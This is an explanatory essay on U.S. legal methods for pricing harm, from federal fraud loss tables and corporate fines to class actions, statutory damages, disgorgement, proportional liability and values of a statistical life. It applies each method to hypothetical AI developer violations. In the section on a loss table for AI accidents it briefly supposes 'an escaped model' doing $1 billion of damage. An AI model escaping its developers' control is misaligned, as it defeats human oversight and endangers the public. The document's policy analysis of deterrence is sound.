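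The U.S. Sentencing Commission, an independent agency in the judicial branch, wrote the loss table in section 2B1.1 of the federal Sentencing Guidelines. According to a Commission report, convictions under more than 300 statutes lead to this section, so the same table applies to embezzlers, forgers and vandals. It would also apply to staff of an AI company who defrauded customers or investors. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2005, judges have had to calculate the guideline range but may sentence above or below it.

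### From dollars to months

Suppose a sales executive at an AI company tells twelve business customers that a model has passed a security audit, when no audit took place. The model turns out to be insecure, and the customers lose a total of $14 million. The executive has no criminal record and pleads guilty to wire fraud.

The court starts from a base level of 7, because wire fraud carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. The loss table in force since November 1, 2026 adds 18 levels for a loss of more than $5 million and up to $15 million, which brings her to 25. Particular features of the crime can add more, and here ten or more victims add 2 levels, for a total of 27. She gets 3 levels off for pleading guilty promptly and 2 for her clean record, which leaves level 22. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Theft, Property Destruction, and Fraud*, 52 percent of people sentenced for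 these crimes in fiscal year 2025 received the clean-record reduction. A final chart combines the level with the offender's criminal history, and for a first offender at level 22 it gives a range of 41 to 51 months in prison.

The loss accounted for 18 of her 27 levels before the reductions. If the same lie had cost the same customers nothing, she would also have avoided the increase for victims, because the guideline counts only people who lost something. Her sentencing range would then have been zero to six months. The next table shows how her range changes with the loss when the rest of the case stays the same.

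| Customers' total loss | Levels added for loss | Guideline range |
|---|---|---|
| None, and none intended | 0 | 0 to 6 months |
| $1 million | 14 | 27 to 33 months |
| $14 million | 18 | 41 to 51 months |
| $100 million | 24 | 78 to 97 months |
| $800 million | 30 | 151 to 188 months |
| $50 billion | 30 | 151 to 188 months |

Punishment rises much more slowly than harm. An $800 million loss is 57 times as large as a $14 million loss, but its sentencing range starts less than four times as high. Once a loss exceeds $750 million, any further increase in the loss doesn't raise the range.

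Loss used to have less effect on fraud sentences. The 1987 fraud table added at most 11 levels for loss. The Commission raised that maximum to 18 in 1989, to 26 in 2001, and to 30 in 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. For a first offender with no other adjustments, the sentencing range at the top of the table now starts at 210 months, up from 24 months in 1987.

### A poor measure of blame

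The executive in the example behaves the same way in every row of the table. The rows differ only in how much her customers had at stake and how soon they noticed the flaw, and she may have known little about either. A loss figure is a much better guide to an offender's blame when she chose the amount, as an embezzler does, than when it depended on other people or the market.

*United States v. Gupta* (2012) is the best-known example. Rajat Gupta, a director of Goldman Sachs, passed boardroom secrets to a hedge fund manager who traded on them. The insider trading guideline uses the same table but applies it to gains instead of losses. The hedge fund's gains of about $5 million accounted for 18 of Gupta's 28 offense levels, although he did not receive the trading profits. His guideline range was 78 to 97 months. Judge Jed Rakoff objected that the guideline made the sentence depend on a single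 number when Congress had told judges to weigh many factors, and he imposed 24 months.

Six years earlier, Judge Rakoff had sentenced Richard Adelson, president of the cancer-testing company Impath, who had joined an accounting fraud in its later stages. Because the company's shares were widely held, the loss reached tens of millions of dollars, and the guidelines recommended life in prison. Rakoff called the result absurd and imposed 42 months.

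In *United States v. Parris* (2008), the loss was much smaller, about $5 million, and added 18 offense levels. But the court also had to add levels for other features of the fraud, such as the number of victims, which brought the sentencing range for the two brothers who ran it to 30 years to life. Judge Frederic Block sentenced each of them to five years.

*Parris* illustrates what critics call double counting. A fraud that causes a large loss usually involves many victims, a complicated scheme and senior people, and the guidelines add levels for each of these on top of the levels for loss. In fiscal year 2025, a third of sentences for theft, property destruction and fraud included an increase for the number of victims or the extent of harm to them. The year before, courts added levels for "sophisticated means" in 20 percent of §2B1.1 cases, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's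 *Public Data Briefing* (2026). Ifrah Law's *White-Collar Sentencing Under the Amended Guidelines* lists both too much reliance on loss and too many add-ons among the fundamental flaws that recent reforms have not addressed.

Judges who write long opinions about a guideline usually dislike it, so these three cases exaggerate how far sentences fall below the range. Still, only 51.5 percent of federal sentences were within the range in fiscal year 2025, and most of the rest were below it, according to Dynamis' *Federal Sentencing Explorer*, a law firm's tool built on Commission data. That figure covers all federal crimes, and some of the low sentences are rewards for helping prosecutors. Even so, if judges sentence outside the range about half the time, the table gives a company only a rough idea of the sentences its managers would face for a violation.

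### Jumps at the thresholds

The table works in steps, so a small difference in loss can change the sentencing range a lot or not at all. If the executive's customers had lost one dollar more than $15 million, her range would have started at 51 months instead of 41. But the table treats a $15 million loss the same as a $6 million one, because both fall in the step from $5 million to $15 million. Steptoe, a law firm, gives the example of a $6,600 loss, which used to fall just above the table's first threshold and add two levels, but now falls well below it. By the U.S. Sentencing Commission's rule of thumb, two levels change the range by about 25 percent.

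Lawyers therefore have good reason to fight over loss amounts near a threshold, and those amounts are often estimates. When a fraud comes to light, the company's shares may fall partly because of the fraud and partly because its whole industry is doing badly. In 2004 a judge sentenced Jamie Olis, an executive at the energy company Dynegy, to more than 24 years, based on a pension fund's loss of more than $100 million on the company's stock. An appeals court threw out the sentence because the calculation had ignored other causes of the fall, and Olis eventually received six years.

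AI accidents would make this problem worse. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital that had left its software unpatched for a year, a court would have to decide how much of the damage came from the developer's decision to skip a safety test. The answer could move the loss several steps up or down the table.

### Losses that never happened

A table based only on actual loss would treat a failed swindler as almost harmless. The guidelines avoid this by using the larger of actual loss and intended loss. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 827* defines intended loss as the financial harm that "the defendant purposely sought to inflict", including harm that could never have occurred, as in a police sting.

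Until November 2024, this rule appeared only in the guideline's commentary. In *United States v. Banks* (2022), Frederick Banks had tried to get money from a currency trading firm by making worthless deposits. The firm lost nothing, but the trial judge counted the $324,000 in attempted deposits and added 12 levels. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighboring states, held that "loss" in the guideline's text meant actual loss, so the commentary could not expand it. For a first offender with a base level of 7, those 12 levels would raise the sentencing range from 0–6 months to 30–37 months.

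Other appeals courts disagreed. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Kirilyuk* relied on an earlier ruling that the word "loss" was ambiguous and accepted the commentary's reading as reasonable. In a mail fraud case before the Fourth Circuit (2026), the trial judge had rejected the same objection because circuit precedent ruled it out. By then, as the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Jihad Morales* (2026) notes, the Commission had moved the definition into the guideline's text. That change settled the question for later versions of the manual.

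In *Beaird v. United States*, the Supreme Court is now considering the wider question of how far courts must defer to the Sentencing Guidelines commentary. According to Baker Donelson's *Supreme Court to Reconsider Deference to Sentencing Guidelines Commentary*, the Court will probably decide by June 2027. Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* reports that the justices seemed skeptical at argument about ending that deference, and that some worried thousands of defendants would seek new sentences.

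Counting intended loss makes it possible to punish a thief whose plan fails, but it does little about recklessness. A developer that skips its safety tests hopes there won't be an accident, so if it gets lucky, both the actual and the intended loss are zero.

### What changed in November 2026

In August 2025 the Commission announced that it would reconsider the role of loss in fraud sentencing (Bishop 2025, *Sentencing Commission Plans To Reassess Fraud Guidelines*). That December it proposed two changes to the table. One would raise the dollar thresholds to account for inflation since the last adjustment in 2015. The other would cut the tiers from sixteen to eight, to simplify the calculation and reduce the number of facts courts have to find.

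Law firms disagree about what the Commission then adopted. Benesch's *New Sentencing Guidelines for Economic Crimes Effective November 1, 2026* (2026) says that the Commission adopted the whole package on April 16, including the halved table and a new enhancement for emotional trauma and other noneconomic harm. *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the Commission unanimously adopted the inflation adjustment but took no action on the table or the enhancement, and Steptoe agrees.

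The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) changes only the dollar amounts in the loss table, which still has sixteen tiers and adds between 0 and 30 levels. The table below shows the old and new thresholds and the number of people in each old tier in fiscal year 2025. The counts come from the Commission's *Number of Sentenced Individuals in Each §2B1.1 Loss Table Category*.

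| Levels added | Loss above (old) | Loss above (since November 2026) | People sentenced, fiscal 2025 (old tiers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | 489 |
| 2 | $6,500 | $9,000 | 161 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $20,000 | 503 |
| 6 | $40,000 | $55,000 | 530 |
| 8 | $95,000 | $150,000 | 367 |
| 10 | $150,000 | $200,000 | 422 |
| 12 | $250,000 | $350,000 | 655 |
| 14 | $550,000 | $750,000 | 653 |
| 16 | $1.5 million | $2 million | 433 |
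| 18 | $3.5 million | $5 million | 304 |
| 20 | $9.5 million | $15 million | 139 |
| 22 | $25 million | $35 million | 58 |
| 24 | $65 million | $90 million | 36 |
| 26 | $150 million | $200 million | 3 |
| 28 | $250 million | $350 million | 8 |
| 30 | $550 million | $750 million | 6 |

Of the 4,767 people, only 17 were in the top three tiers. The median loss for theft, property destruction and fraud was $239,730. Courts often sentence frauds of that size but have very little experience with losses near the billion-dollar threshold in AI laws.

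According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Prison and Sentencing Impact Assessments for 2026 Guideline Amendments*, the inflation adjustment would have changed the sentence in 1,209 of 5,236 cases (23 percent) if it had applied in fiscal year 2024. The average sentence in those cases would have fallen from 35 months to 28.

Part of the change is due to rounding. Adjusting the old $9.5 million threshold for the 36 percent rise in prices would give about $12.9 million. The Commission rounds amounts of that size to the nearest $5 million, so the new threshold is $15 million. The sales executive's $14 million loss falls between the two figures, so rounding lowers the bottom of her range by ten months.

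The new thresholds do not apply to people already sentenced. Sentencing Matters Substack's *From the Archive* (2026) quotes a notice in which the Commission explained that three commissioners might have voted to make the thresholds retroactive, but the law requires four votes. Law360's *Why Wait?* reported that some defense lawyers persuaded judges to take account of the new thresholds before their November effective date.

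The eight-tier table may not have been an improvement. It would have removed every second threshold, leaving fewer disputes about which side of a threshold a loss falls on. But under the main version, the remaining steps would have been four levels high instead of two, so each dispute would have mattered about twice as much. With the inflation adjustment, the top tier would have begun at $350 million, even further below the scale of a catastrophe. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice of Final 2026-2027 Priorities* includes a broad review of the guidelines for their fortieth anniversary but no specific plan for the loss table.

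### Fines for companies

Chapter 8 of the guidelines has a separate formula for fining organizations that avoids some of these problems. The court begins with a base fine, which is the largest of the amount a table assigns to the offense level, the company's gain from the offense, and the loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The table's highest amount rose from $150 million to $200 million in November 2026, but the gain and the loss have no upper limit. If a crime recklessly causes $10 billion in losses, the base fine is at least $10 billion.

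The court then works out a culpability score. It starts at 5 and rises if senior managers took part, the company has offended before or it obstructed the investigation. It falls if the company had an effective compliance program, cooperated or reported itself. The score determines two multipliers that set the bottom and top of the fine range. They run from 0.05 and 0.2 for the least culpable companies to 2 and 4 for the most culpable.

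Suppose prosecutors also convict the sales executive's employer, which has 1,500 employees and a senior manager who knew about the lie. The base fine is the $14 million loss, because that exceeds the $10 million the table assigns to offense level 27. The company's size and the manager's role raise its culpability score to 9. If the company cooperates and accepts responsibility once investigators arrive, the score falls to 7, the multipliers are 1.4 and 2.8, and the fine range is $19.6 million to $39.2 million. If it had also reported itself promptly, before anyone was investigating, the score would be 4 and the range $11.2 million to $22.4 million. Chapter 8 therefore reduces the fine for a company that confesses, and it takes more account of the company's behavior than the loss table does of the executive's.

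Because the base fine can be based on gain, a company can also be fined when its violation happens to cause no harm. If Congress made it a crime to skip promised safety tests and brought that crime under chapter 8, a developer that saved $50 million by skipping them would have a base fine of $50 million even if no accident followed. With a culpability score of 7, the fine range would be $70 million to $140 million.

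If the gain were hard to prove, the court would have to rely on the table. An offense at level 7 has a base fine of $20,000, so even with the highest multiplier the company would pay $80,000, less than a tenth of California's $1 million maximum.

Unlike the deterrence multiplier, which makes up for offenders who escape, the culpability multiplier does not depend on the chance of detection. If the state catches one such developer in five, the fine has to exceed $250 million to outweigh a $50 million gain. But a separate federal statute limits the fine on a single felony count to $500,000 or twice the gain or loss, whichever is greatest. For this developer the limit would be $100 million, which deters only if the state catches at least half of all offenders.

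The formula also excludes some crimes, including most environmental ones, for which judges set company fines under more general instructions. It would cover an AI safety crime only if the Commission included it. Chapter 8 also applies only after a criminal conviction, and the penalties in the state AI laws are civil.

### The case for using harm anyway

Defenders of loss-based tables argue mainly that they make sentencing more consistent. Two judges with the same facts get the same starting point. A judge who departs from it has to explain why, and an appeals court can review the explanation. Without a table, the sentence depends more on which judge the defendant gets.

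Tables also make it harder for judges to be lenient with wealthy defendants. When the Commission wrote its first guidelines in 1987, it said courts had been giving probation too often for economic crimes such as fraud, embezzlement and tax evasion, and it meant to change that. White-collar defendants usually have clean records, good lawyers and respectable friends. Bill Gates and Kofi Annan both wrote to Rakoff on Gupta's behalf. Rakoff's stated reasons for the 24-month sentence had nothing to do with who signed the letters, but burglars rarely have such letters written for them. Executives of frontier developers would have at least as many prominent supporters as Gupta did.

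A further argument is that courts can observe harm by adding up invoices and bank statements, but can only infer what a manager was thinking or how likely an accident looked beforehand. Even a fine based on a poor estimate of harm often deters, as the earlier comparison of harm-based and gain-based fines showed.

The strongest objection to loss-based tables is that they punish bad luck. If two developers skip the same test and only one has an accident, only that one is punished. Many people find that unfair, but it need not weaken deterrence, because both developers face the same risk of punishment when they decide whether to skip the test. If skipping it adds a 2 percent chance of a $10 billion accident, and the developer is certain to pay for the full harm if the accident happens, its expected penalty is $200 million, which equals the expected harm. A legislature that cares only about deterrence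 could therefore accept the unfairness.

That argument works only if the penalty keeps growing with the harm and the offender can pay it. The loss table for individuals fails the first condition, and no prison sentence can fully meet it because lifespans are limited. If the executive who decided to skip the tests were certain to get 151 months after a disaster, roughly the figure for losses above $750 million in the earlier example, a 2 percent risk of disaster would mean an expected sentence of about three months. People may fear prison more than such averages suggest, but three months is a weak deterrent against a large bonus for launching early.

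### A loss table for AI accidents

The biggest problem for AI is that the table's highest tier begins at $750 million. Recent AI laws set the threshold for catastrophe at $1 billion in property damage, so every AI accident that meets that definition would fall in the same tier, whether it cost $1 billion or $1 trillion. The same problem has already arisen in financial crime. The judge who sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, found losses of more than $11 billion, which added the same 30 levels as a loss of $551 million would have at the time.

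The penalty is flat within the top tier, so it gives an offender there no reason to limit further harm. This matters most while an accident is still happening. Once an escaped model has done $1 billion of damage, the table gives its developer's managers no reason to take an expensive step, such as shutting down a data center, to prevent more. A harm-based scale for AI would need to keep rising without a top tier, as the base fine for companies does.

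The loss table adds nothing for a near miss. When the developer in the example skips its tests, the loss is zero 98 times in 100. A separate provision in Section 2B1.1 adds two levels and sets a minimum of level 14 when an offender consciously or recklessly risks death or serious injury. For a first offender, level 14 means 15 to 21 months before any reductions. But the increase doesn't depend on how many people the offender endangered.

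Other guidelines have measured danger more directly. The one for less toxic pollution used to add 11 levels when an offense created a substantial likelihood of death or serious injury, whether or not anyone was hurt. The U.S. Sentencing Commission deleted that provision in November 2026, along with 25 others, because no court had applied it in five years. At the same time, it deleted a rule that punished falsifying environmental records as severely as the pollution they concealed. The deletions show only that cases fitting these rules rarely came up, not that the rules were bad ideas. A legislature might want both kinds of rule for AI, where hiding an incident may be as dangerous as causing one.

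A loss table also counts only money. If a model helped someone release a pathogen that killed 60 people but damaged no property, the table would count the deaths only through their financial consequences, such as medical bills. The dropped proposal would have added two to four levels for substantial noneconomic harm. The Commission's own cases gave it little reason to adopt the proposal, since in a sample of 7,309 victims of §2B1.1 offenses, 94 percent had suffered economic harm and fewer than 1 percent had died. AI laws, by contrast, list about 50 deaths or serious injuries alongside the billion dollars. Any scale for AI harms would have to count both deaths and dollars, either by assigning a money value to each life or by giving deaths their own steps.

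Loss tables work best for diffuse harm, because a court adds all the victims' losses together. If the developer's staff had caused the losses by fraud, the flawed chatbot that cost ten million users five dollars each would count as a $50 million loss and add 22 levels. The court still needs a credible estimate of the total, and it can count only losses that can be expressed in money.

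## Pricing harms spread thinly over many people

A court can add up millions of small losses only after somebody brings a case, and when harm is diffuse, usually nobody does. Suppose a developer sells an AI assistant that pays users' bills, but skips a $30 million round of testing that would have revealed that the assistant sometimes pays late. Ten million users each pay two $10 late fees, losing $200 million in total.

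If one user in a thousand claims the money back, the developer pays 10,000 people $20 each, or $200,000, and comes out $29.8 million ahead. If someone instead sues on behalf of all ten million users and recovers their full losses, the developer pays $200 million and would have been much better off running the tests.

One claim in a thousand is plausible. The filing fee in a small-claims court can exceed $20, and the claimant may also have to take a morning off work. Many users will never notice the late fees, or will assume they forgot the bills themselves. Those who do suspect the assistant may struggle to prove it was at fault, since people also pay bills late without any AI involved.

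The next table applies the main remedies to this example.

| Remedy | Calculation | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Individual claims only | 10,000 people × $20 | $200,000 |
| One fine at California's maximum | 1 violation × $1 million | $1 million |
| Group lawsuit, 10% of users claim, developer keeps the rest | 1 million people × $20 | $20 million |
| Surrender of the gain | Cost of the skipped tests | $30 million |
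| Group lawsuit, developer keeps nothing | 10 million people × $20 | $200 million |
| Fixed damages of $500 per person | 10 million people × $500 | $5 billion |
| Fixed damages of $500 per late bill | 20 million bills × $500 | $10 billion |

California's frontier AI law addresses catastrophic risk, so it wouldn't cover late bills. The table includes its maximum penalty, which works out to ten cents per user, for comparison.

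### Suing as a group

In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. Their lawyers usually take a share of the winnings, so $20 claims become worth a lawyer's time when ten million people have them.

In September 2025 a jury found that Google had invaded people's privacy by collecting data on their app use after they had switched off a tracking setting. The case covered about 98 million phones, and the award worked out to about $4 per phone, according to Fortune's *Google hit with $425.7 million verdict for spying on users' smartphones* (2025). Hardly any of those people would have sued alone for that amount.

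Google then asked the judge to break up the class, arguing that each user's case needed its own proof. Judge Richard Seeborg of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused in his *Order Denying Motion for Equitable Relief and Denying Motion to Decertify* (2026). The users complained that Google had collected data after saying it wouldn't, and they could prove that for everyone at once. A developer that made one false safety claim to all its customers would be in much the same position. Customers would find it harder to sue as a class if the harm depended on what a chatbot told each person.

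Winning a class action doesn't guarantee that the company pays for all the harm, because class members often have to file a claim to get their money. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) mentions estimates that fewer than 10 percent file one on average. If the unclaimed money goes back to the company, a low claim rate can make the violation profitable again. In the bill-paying example, the developer would pay $20 million after saving $30 million.

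Companies can also prevent many class actions through their terms of service, which often require customers to take complaints to a private arbitrator one at a time. The Supreme Court enforced such a clause in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). These clauses don't bind state attorneys general or people who never agreed to them.

### Fixed sums per person or per act

Some real losses, such as the annoyance of an unwanted call, are hard to prove in dollars. For these, a legislature can set statutory damages, a fixed sum or range that a victim can collect without proving a financial loss. The total then depends on what the court counts, such as each call or each victim.

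Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle had scanned the fingerprints of up to 9,500 employees and estimated that damages could exceed $17 billion, or about $1.8 million per employee, according to Insurance Journal's *Illinois Supreme Court* (2023). Counting one violation per employee would bring the total to between $9.5 million and $47.5 million.

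Inside Class Actions' *New BIPA Claims Accrue With Every Scan or Transmission of Biometric Information* (2023) notes that the ruling left trial judges free to award less than the $17 billion. But a company facing that figure has a strong reason to settle even when the case against it is weak.

The legislature amended the law within 18 months. Under the amendment, effective August 2, 2024, a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method commits only one violation. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the amendment to lawsuits already pending when it passed, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). A penalty far above the harm may therefore deter less than its size suggests, because companies can expect someone to reduce it before they pay.

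The choice of unit matters more for software because software can repeat an act millions of times. If a developer broke one promise in its safety framework and ten million people used the model, the maximum penalty in California could be $1 million if a court counted the promise or $10 trillion if it counted the users, because the law doesn't define "violation." No court is likely to accept the second figure.

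Counting the people affected is usually better than counting acts, because the number of people tracks diffuse harm more closely. The amount per person can include the deterrence multiplier. If lawsuits like the one over the late bills succeed one time in three, a penalty of $60 per person, or $600 million in total, would make the developer pay $200 million on average, equal to the harm.

### The constitutional limit on totals

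American courts can also cut a total grossly out of proportion to the offense. The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022). ViSalus, a marketing company, had made 1,850,440 unlawful robocalls. Federal law entitles each recipient to at least $500 per call, so the trial court ordered ViSalus to pay $925,220,000, although the plaintiffs could not quantify any actual loss.

ViSalus accepted that $500 for one call was constitutional but argued that the total was not. The appeals court agreed that a total can violate due process even if each penalty is lawful, if the total is "wholly disproportioned" to the offense and "obviously unreasonable". It told the trial judge to consider seven factors, including the amount per person, the total, how culpable the company was and what courts had awarded in similar cases. But it said a total would fail this test "only very rarely",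 because legislatures are entitled to punish.

The test takes account of how important the law is and how much deterrence it needs. That should help a large award for a dangerous AI violation survive, particularly if the legislature has explained why smaller sums wouldn't work. The Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Limits to Congress's Statutory Damages Authority* (2022) reported that the Supreme Court had not decided how the test applies to such totals and that the appeals courts disagreed.

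Nobody knows in advance where the limit is. In *Montera*, a later case, the trial court awarded $8.3 million in statutory damages, and the Ninth Circuit gave the plaintiffs another chance to argue for $91 million without saying which figure was right, according to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Gives Plaintiffs Second Chance at $91 Million in Statutory Damages* (2024).

When *Wakefield* returned to the trial court, the judge postponed the constitutional question until people had filed their claims. If they claimed 15 percent or less of the money, at most about $139 million, he saw little risk of a constitutional problem and said the rest might go back to ViSalus. Klotz (2024), in *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue*, objects that the judge never explained why 15 percent would be acceptable. The plan is also an odd way to deter violations, since ViSalus would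 pay less if fewer of its victims filed claims.

Congress can prevent excessive awards by capping total damages. The Truth in Lending Act limits statutory damages in a class action to $1 million or 1 percent of the defendant's net worth, whichever is lower. But $1 million is trivial for a large company, and it comes to only ten cents each for a class of ten million people. A cap set at some multiple of the estimated harm would rule out a figure like White Castle's $17 billion while still imposing a meaningful penalty.

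### A per-item penalty for an AI company

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case rather than a safety case, shows how much per-item damages can cost an AI developer. Authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated copies of their books. The company agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, and a federal judge gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026.

Copyright law normally allows statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The settlement covered 482,460 works.

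| Amount per work | Total |
|---|---|
| $750 (legal minimum) | $362 million |
| About $3,100 (settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (normal maximum) | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum for willful infringement) | $72.4 billion |

The highest total is 200 times the lowest for the same conduct. Some authors objected that $1.5 billion was too little when the law allowed so much more. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), the judge answered that a multibillion-dollar verdict would carry "its own major risk for the class", because courts have repeatedly warned of due process limits on awards of that size. These limits can therefore lower what a company pays even when no court applies them.

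None of the settlement money goes back to Anthropic, so the number of claims doesn't affect what the company pays. Rights holders filed claims for 91.3 percent of the works, according to Writer Beware. The payment of about $3,000 a book made filing worthwhile, and the administrators had a list of titles and reached the rights holders of nearly all of them. A developer's paying customers would be about as easy to find, but people harmed by a model they never used would be harder to find.

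The settlement amount also has little to do with the value of one lost sale per book, which might be $20 or $30. A safety regulator that copied the method would have to decide what to count and how much to charge for each unit without much help from this case.

### Taking the profit

Courts can sometimes order disgorgement, which requires a company to give up the profit it made from breaking the law. This avoids pricing each victim's loss, but someone still has to separate the unlawful profit from the company's other profit.

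The plaintiffs in the Google case asked for $2.36 billion of disgorgement on top of their damages, or about $24 per phone. They needed only "a reasonable approximation" of the profits that the violation caused, without tracing particular dollars, but Judge Seeborg found their estimate insufficiently supported. He also held that damages were an adequate remedy, which rules out this kind of disgorgement in federal court. If the plaintiffs' figure was right, Google kept more than $1.9 billion in profit from the violation after paying damages.

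That is acceptable if the penalty is meant only to charge for the harm, but not if it is meant to stop companies from misleading people about privacy or safety. The case also weakens one argument for fines based on gain, which is that the figures are in the company's own books. Those books may show what a product earned but not how much of that came from one broken promise.

### Fines that count victims

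A public enforcer can seek a fine for the whole harm without finding the victims or waiting for them to file claims. New Mexico did this when it sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, for misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children.

The jury found 75,000 violations, 37,500 under each of two provisions, and imposed the maximum of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million. A juror said the 37,500 figure reflected the panel's estimate of how many teenagers in the state may have been affected, according to Quartz. The state had asked for about $2 billion, based on Meta's figure of 208,000 monthly teenage users, so the two sums differ only because the state counted more teenagers.

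A judge later ruled that the platforms were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million toward repairing the damage to young people's mental health. That brought the total to $942 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). The $567 million is based on the cost of repairing the harm, which avoids having to put a dollar value on a teenager's distress.

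The Durango Herald reported that Meta was worth about $1.5 trillion at the time of the jury's verdict and that its shares rose 5 percent in early after-hours trading. But New Mexico has about 0.6 percent of the country's population. If every state won the same penalty per resident, Meta would owe around $60 billion. One state's fine can easily be too small for a company that operates everywhere, unless other states also impose fines.

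### Paying for a share of the cause

All these remedies assume that someone can show what caused the harm. Courts normally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused a particular person's loss, and that test can give absurd results when harm is diffuse.

Suppose 1,000 users of a health chatbot would have gone to hospital this year in any case. After a flawed update, 1,200 go. The update caused 200 of the stays, but nobody can tell which ones. For each patient, the chance that the update caused the stay is 200 in 1,200, or 17 percent. No patient can show a chance above 50 percent, so the developer pays nothing. If the update had instead caused 1,100 extra stays, the chance would be 52 percent for every patient. The developer would then pay for all 2,100 stays, nearly twice the number the update caused.

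Proportional liability removes this jump by making the developer pay each patient a share of the loss equal to the probability that the update caused it. If each stay costs $30,000, each of the 1,200 patients receives $5,000. The total, $6 million, equals the cost of the 200 stays that the update caused.

The best-known American step in this direction is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell later developed tumors. Many companies had sold the same drug, and she could not show whose pills her mother took. The California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each would pay according to its market share unless it proved it could not have made those pills.

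Courts in other states took different approaches. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), New York's highest court divided liability by national market share and held companies liable even if they could prove they had not made a particular plaintiff's pills. This rule is good deterrence because each company pays for the risk it created across the whole market, though it makes little sense as compensation from whoever hurt the plaintiff. The same court declined to apply market-share liability to handguns in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), partly because guns, unlike DES pills, were not all equally risky.

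AI models aren't equally risky, so if courts divided the cost of bad medical advice by market share, a careful developer would pay for harm caused by its careless rivals. Chat logs can often show which model a person used, so *Sindell*'s problem of not knowing whose product caused the harm may be less common in AI. It will often be harder to tell whether the harm would have happened without the model.

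Developers may hold the best evidence of how many hospital stays a chatbot update caused. They often release an update to some users before others, so an investigator could compare hospital stays in the two groups. Without such a comparison, the estimate is much less reliable, because people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms are probably sicker than people who don't. A regulator that wants to use proportional liability should therefore require developers to keep release records and logs.

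### Putting a price on deaths and injuries

An enforcer that bases a fine on harm also needs a dollar value for each death. US agencies already use one when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The current value in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million, for analyses with a 2025 base year.

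This "value of a statistical life" comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk, and it isn't a judgment about what anyone's life is worth. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The department relies mainly on studies of the extra wages workers receive for dangerous jobs.

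To price an injury, the federal trucking regulator's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) multiplies that value by a fraction that rises with severity. It adds medical bills, lost work and other economic costs separately. The next table applies the fractions to the $14.2 million figure.

| Severity | Fraction of a statistical life | Value |
|---|---|---|
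| Minor | 0.003 | $43,000 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.5 million |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.8 million |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.4 million |
| Fatal | 1 | $14.2 million |

By these figures, 50 deaths come to $710 million and 50 serious injuries to about $75 million. Recent AI laws treat either outcome as a catastrophe equivalent to $1 billion of property damage, but a fine based on the official values would be much lower for the injuries than for the property damage.

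The method suits diffuse risk well. Suppose a flaw adds a one-in-a-million chance of death for each of 100 million users. Nobody would sue over a risk that small, which comes to $14.20 per user. But the flaw would be expected to cause 100 deaths, which come to $1.42 billion.

The official figure of $14.2 million per life works less well when the risk to each person is large, which makes it a poor guide to a catastrophe that threatens much of the population. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* warns against using a constant value once the amount people would pay becomes a substantial part of their income. At $14.2 million per life, removing a 1 in 10 chance of death would be worth $1.42 million to each person, far more than most people could pay.

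A developer could also challenge the figure, because federal agencies don't agree on how to put a dollar value on lives. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped doing so for the lives that clean air rules save by cutting fine particles and ozone, calling its past estimates too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The next month the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance that had valued children's lives at twice the adult figure (PolicyRisk, 2026), which would matter when setting a penalty over a chatbot popular with teenagers. A legislature could avoid much of this dispute by setting a value in the statute and adjusting it for inflation.

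### Harms without a usable price

Other harms from AI are harder to price. A chatbot might make millions of people slightly lonelier, or persuade them of something false. Many of them will enjoy using it and won't think of themselves as victims. Economists could ask people what they would pay to avoid such effects, but the answers might be unreliable. Even for the risk of death, the Department of Transportation found that the amounts people give in surveys don't consistently rise in proportion to the risk.

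Harm from election interference is even harder to price. A model that sends misleading messages to five million voters might change the result even if no one could prove that it changed any one person's vote. Adding up each voter's small loss would miss most of the harm, which falls on the whole country, and an honest election has no sensible market price. The same problem arises when fake videos gradually lead people to distrust real ones, with the added difficulty that dozens of companies contribute to the harm.

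An enforcer can't base a fine for such conduct on measured harm. It could charge the company for repair where repair is possible, as the New Mexico court did, but elections are expensive to rerun and money can't restore trust. A legislature would do better to ban specific conduct, such as knowingly running a covert influence campaign, and set the fine well above what the company could gain from it.

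## When the harm exceeds what the firm can pay

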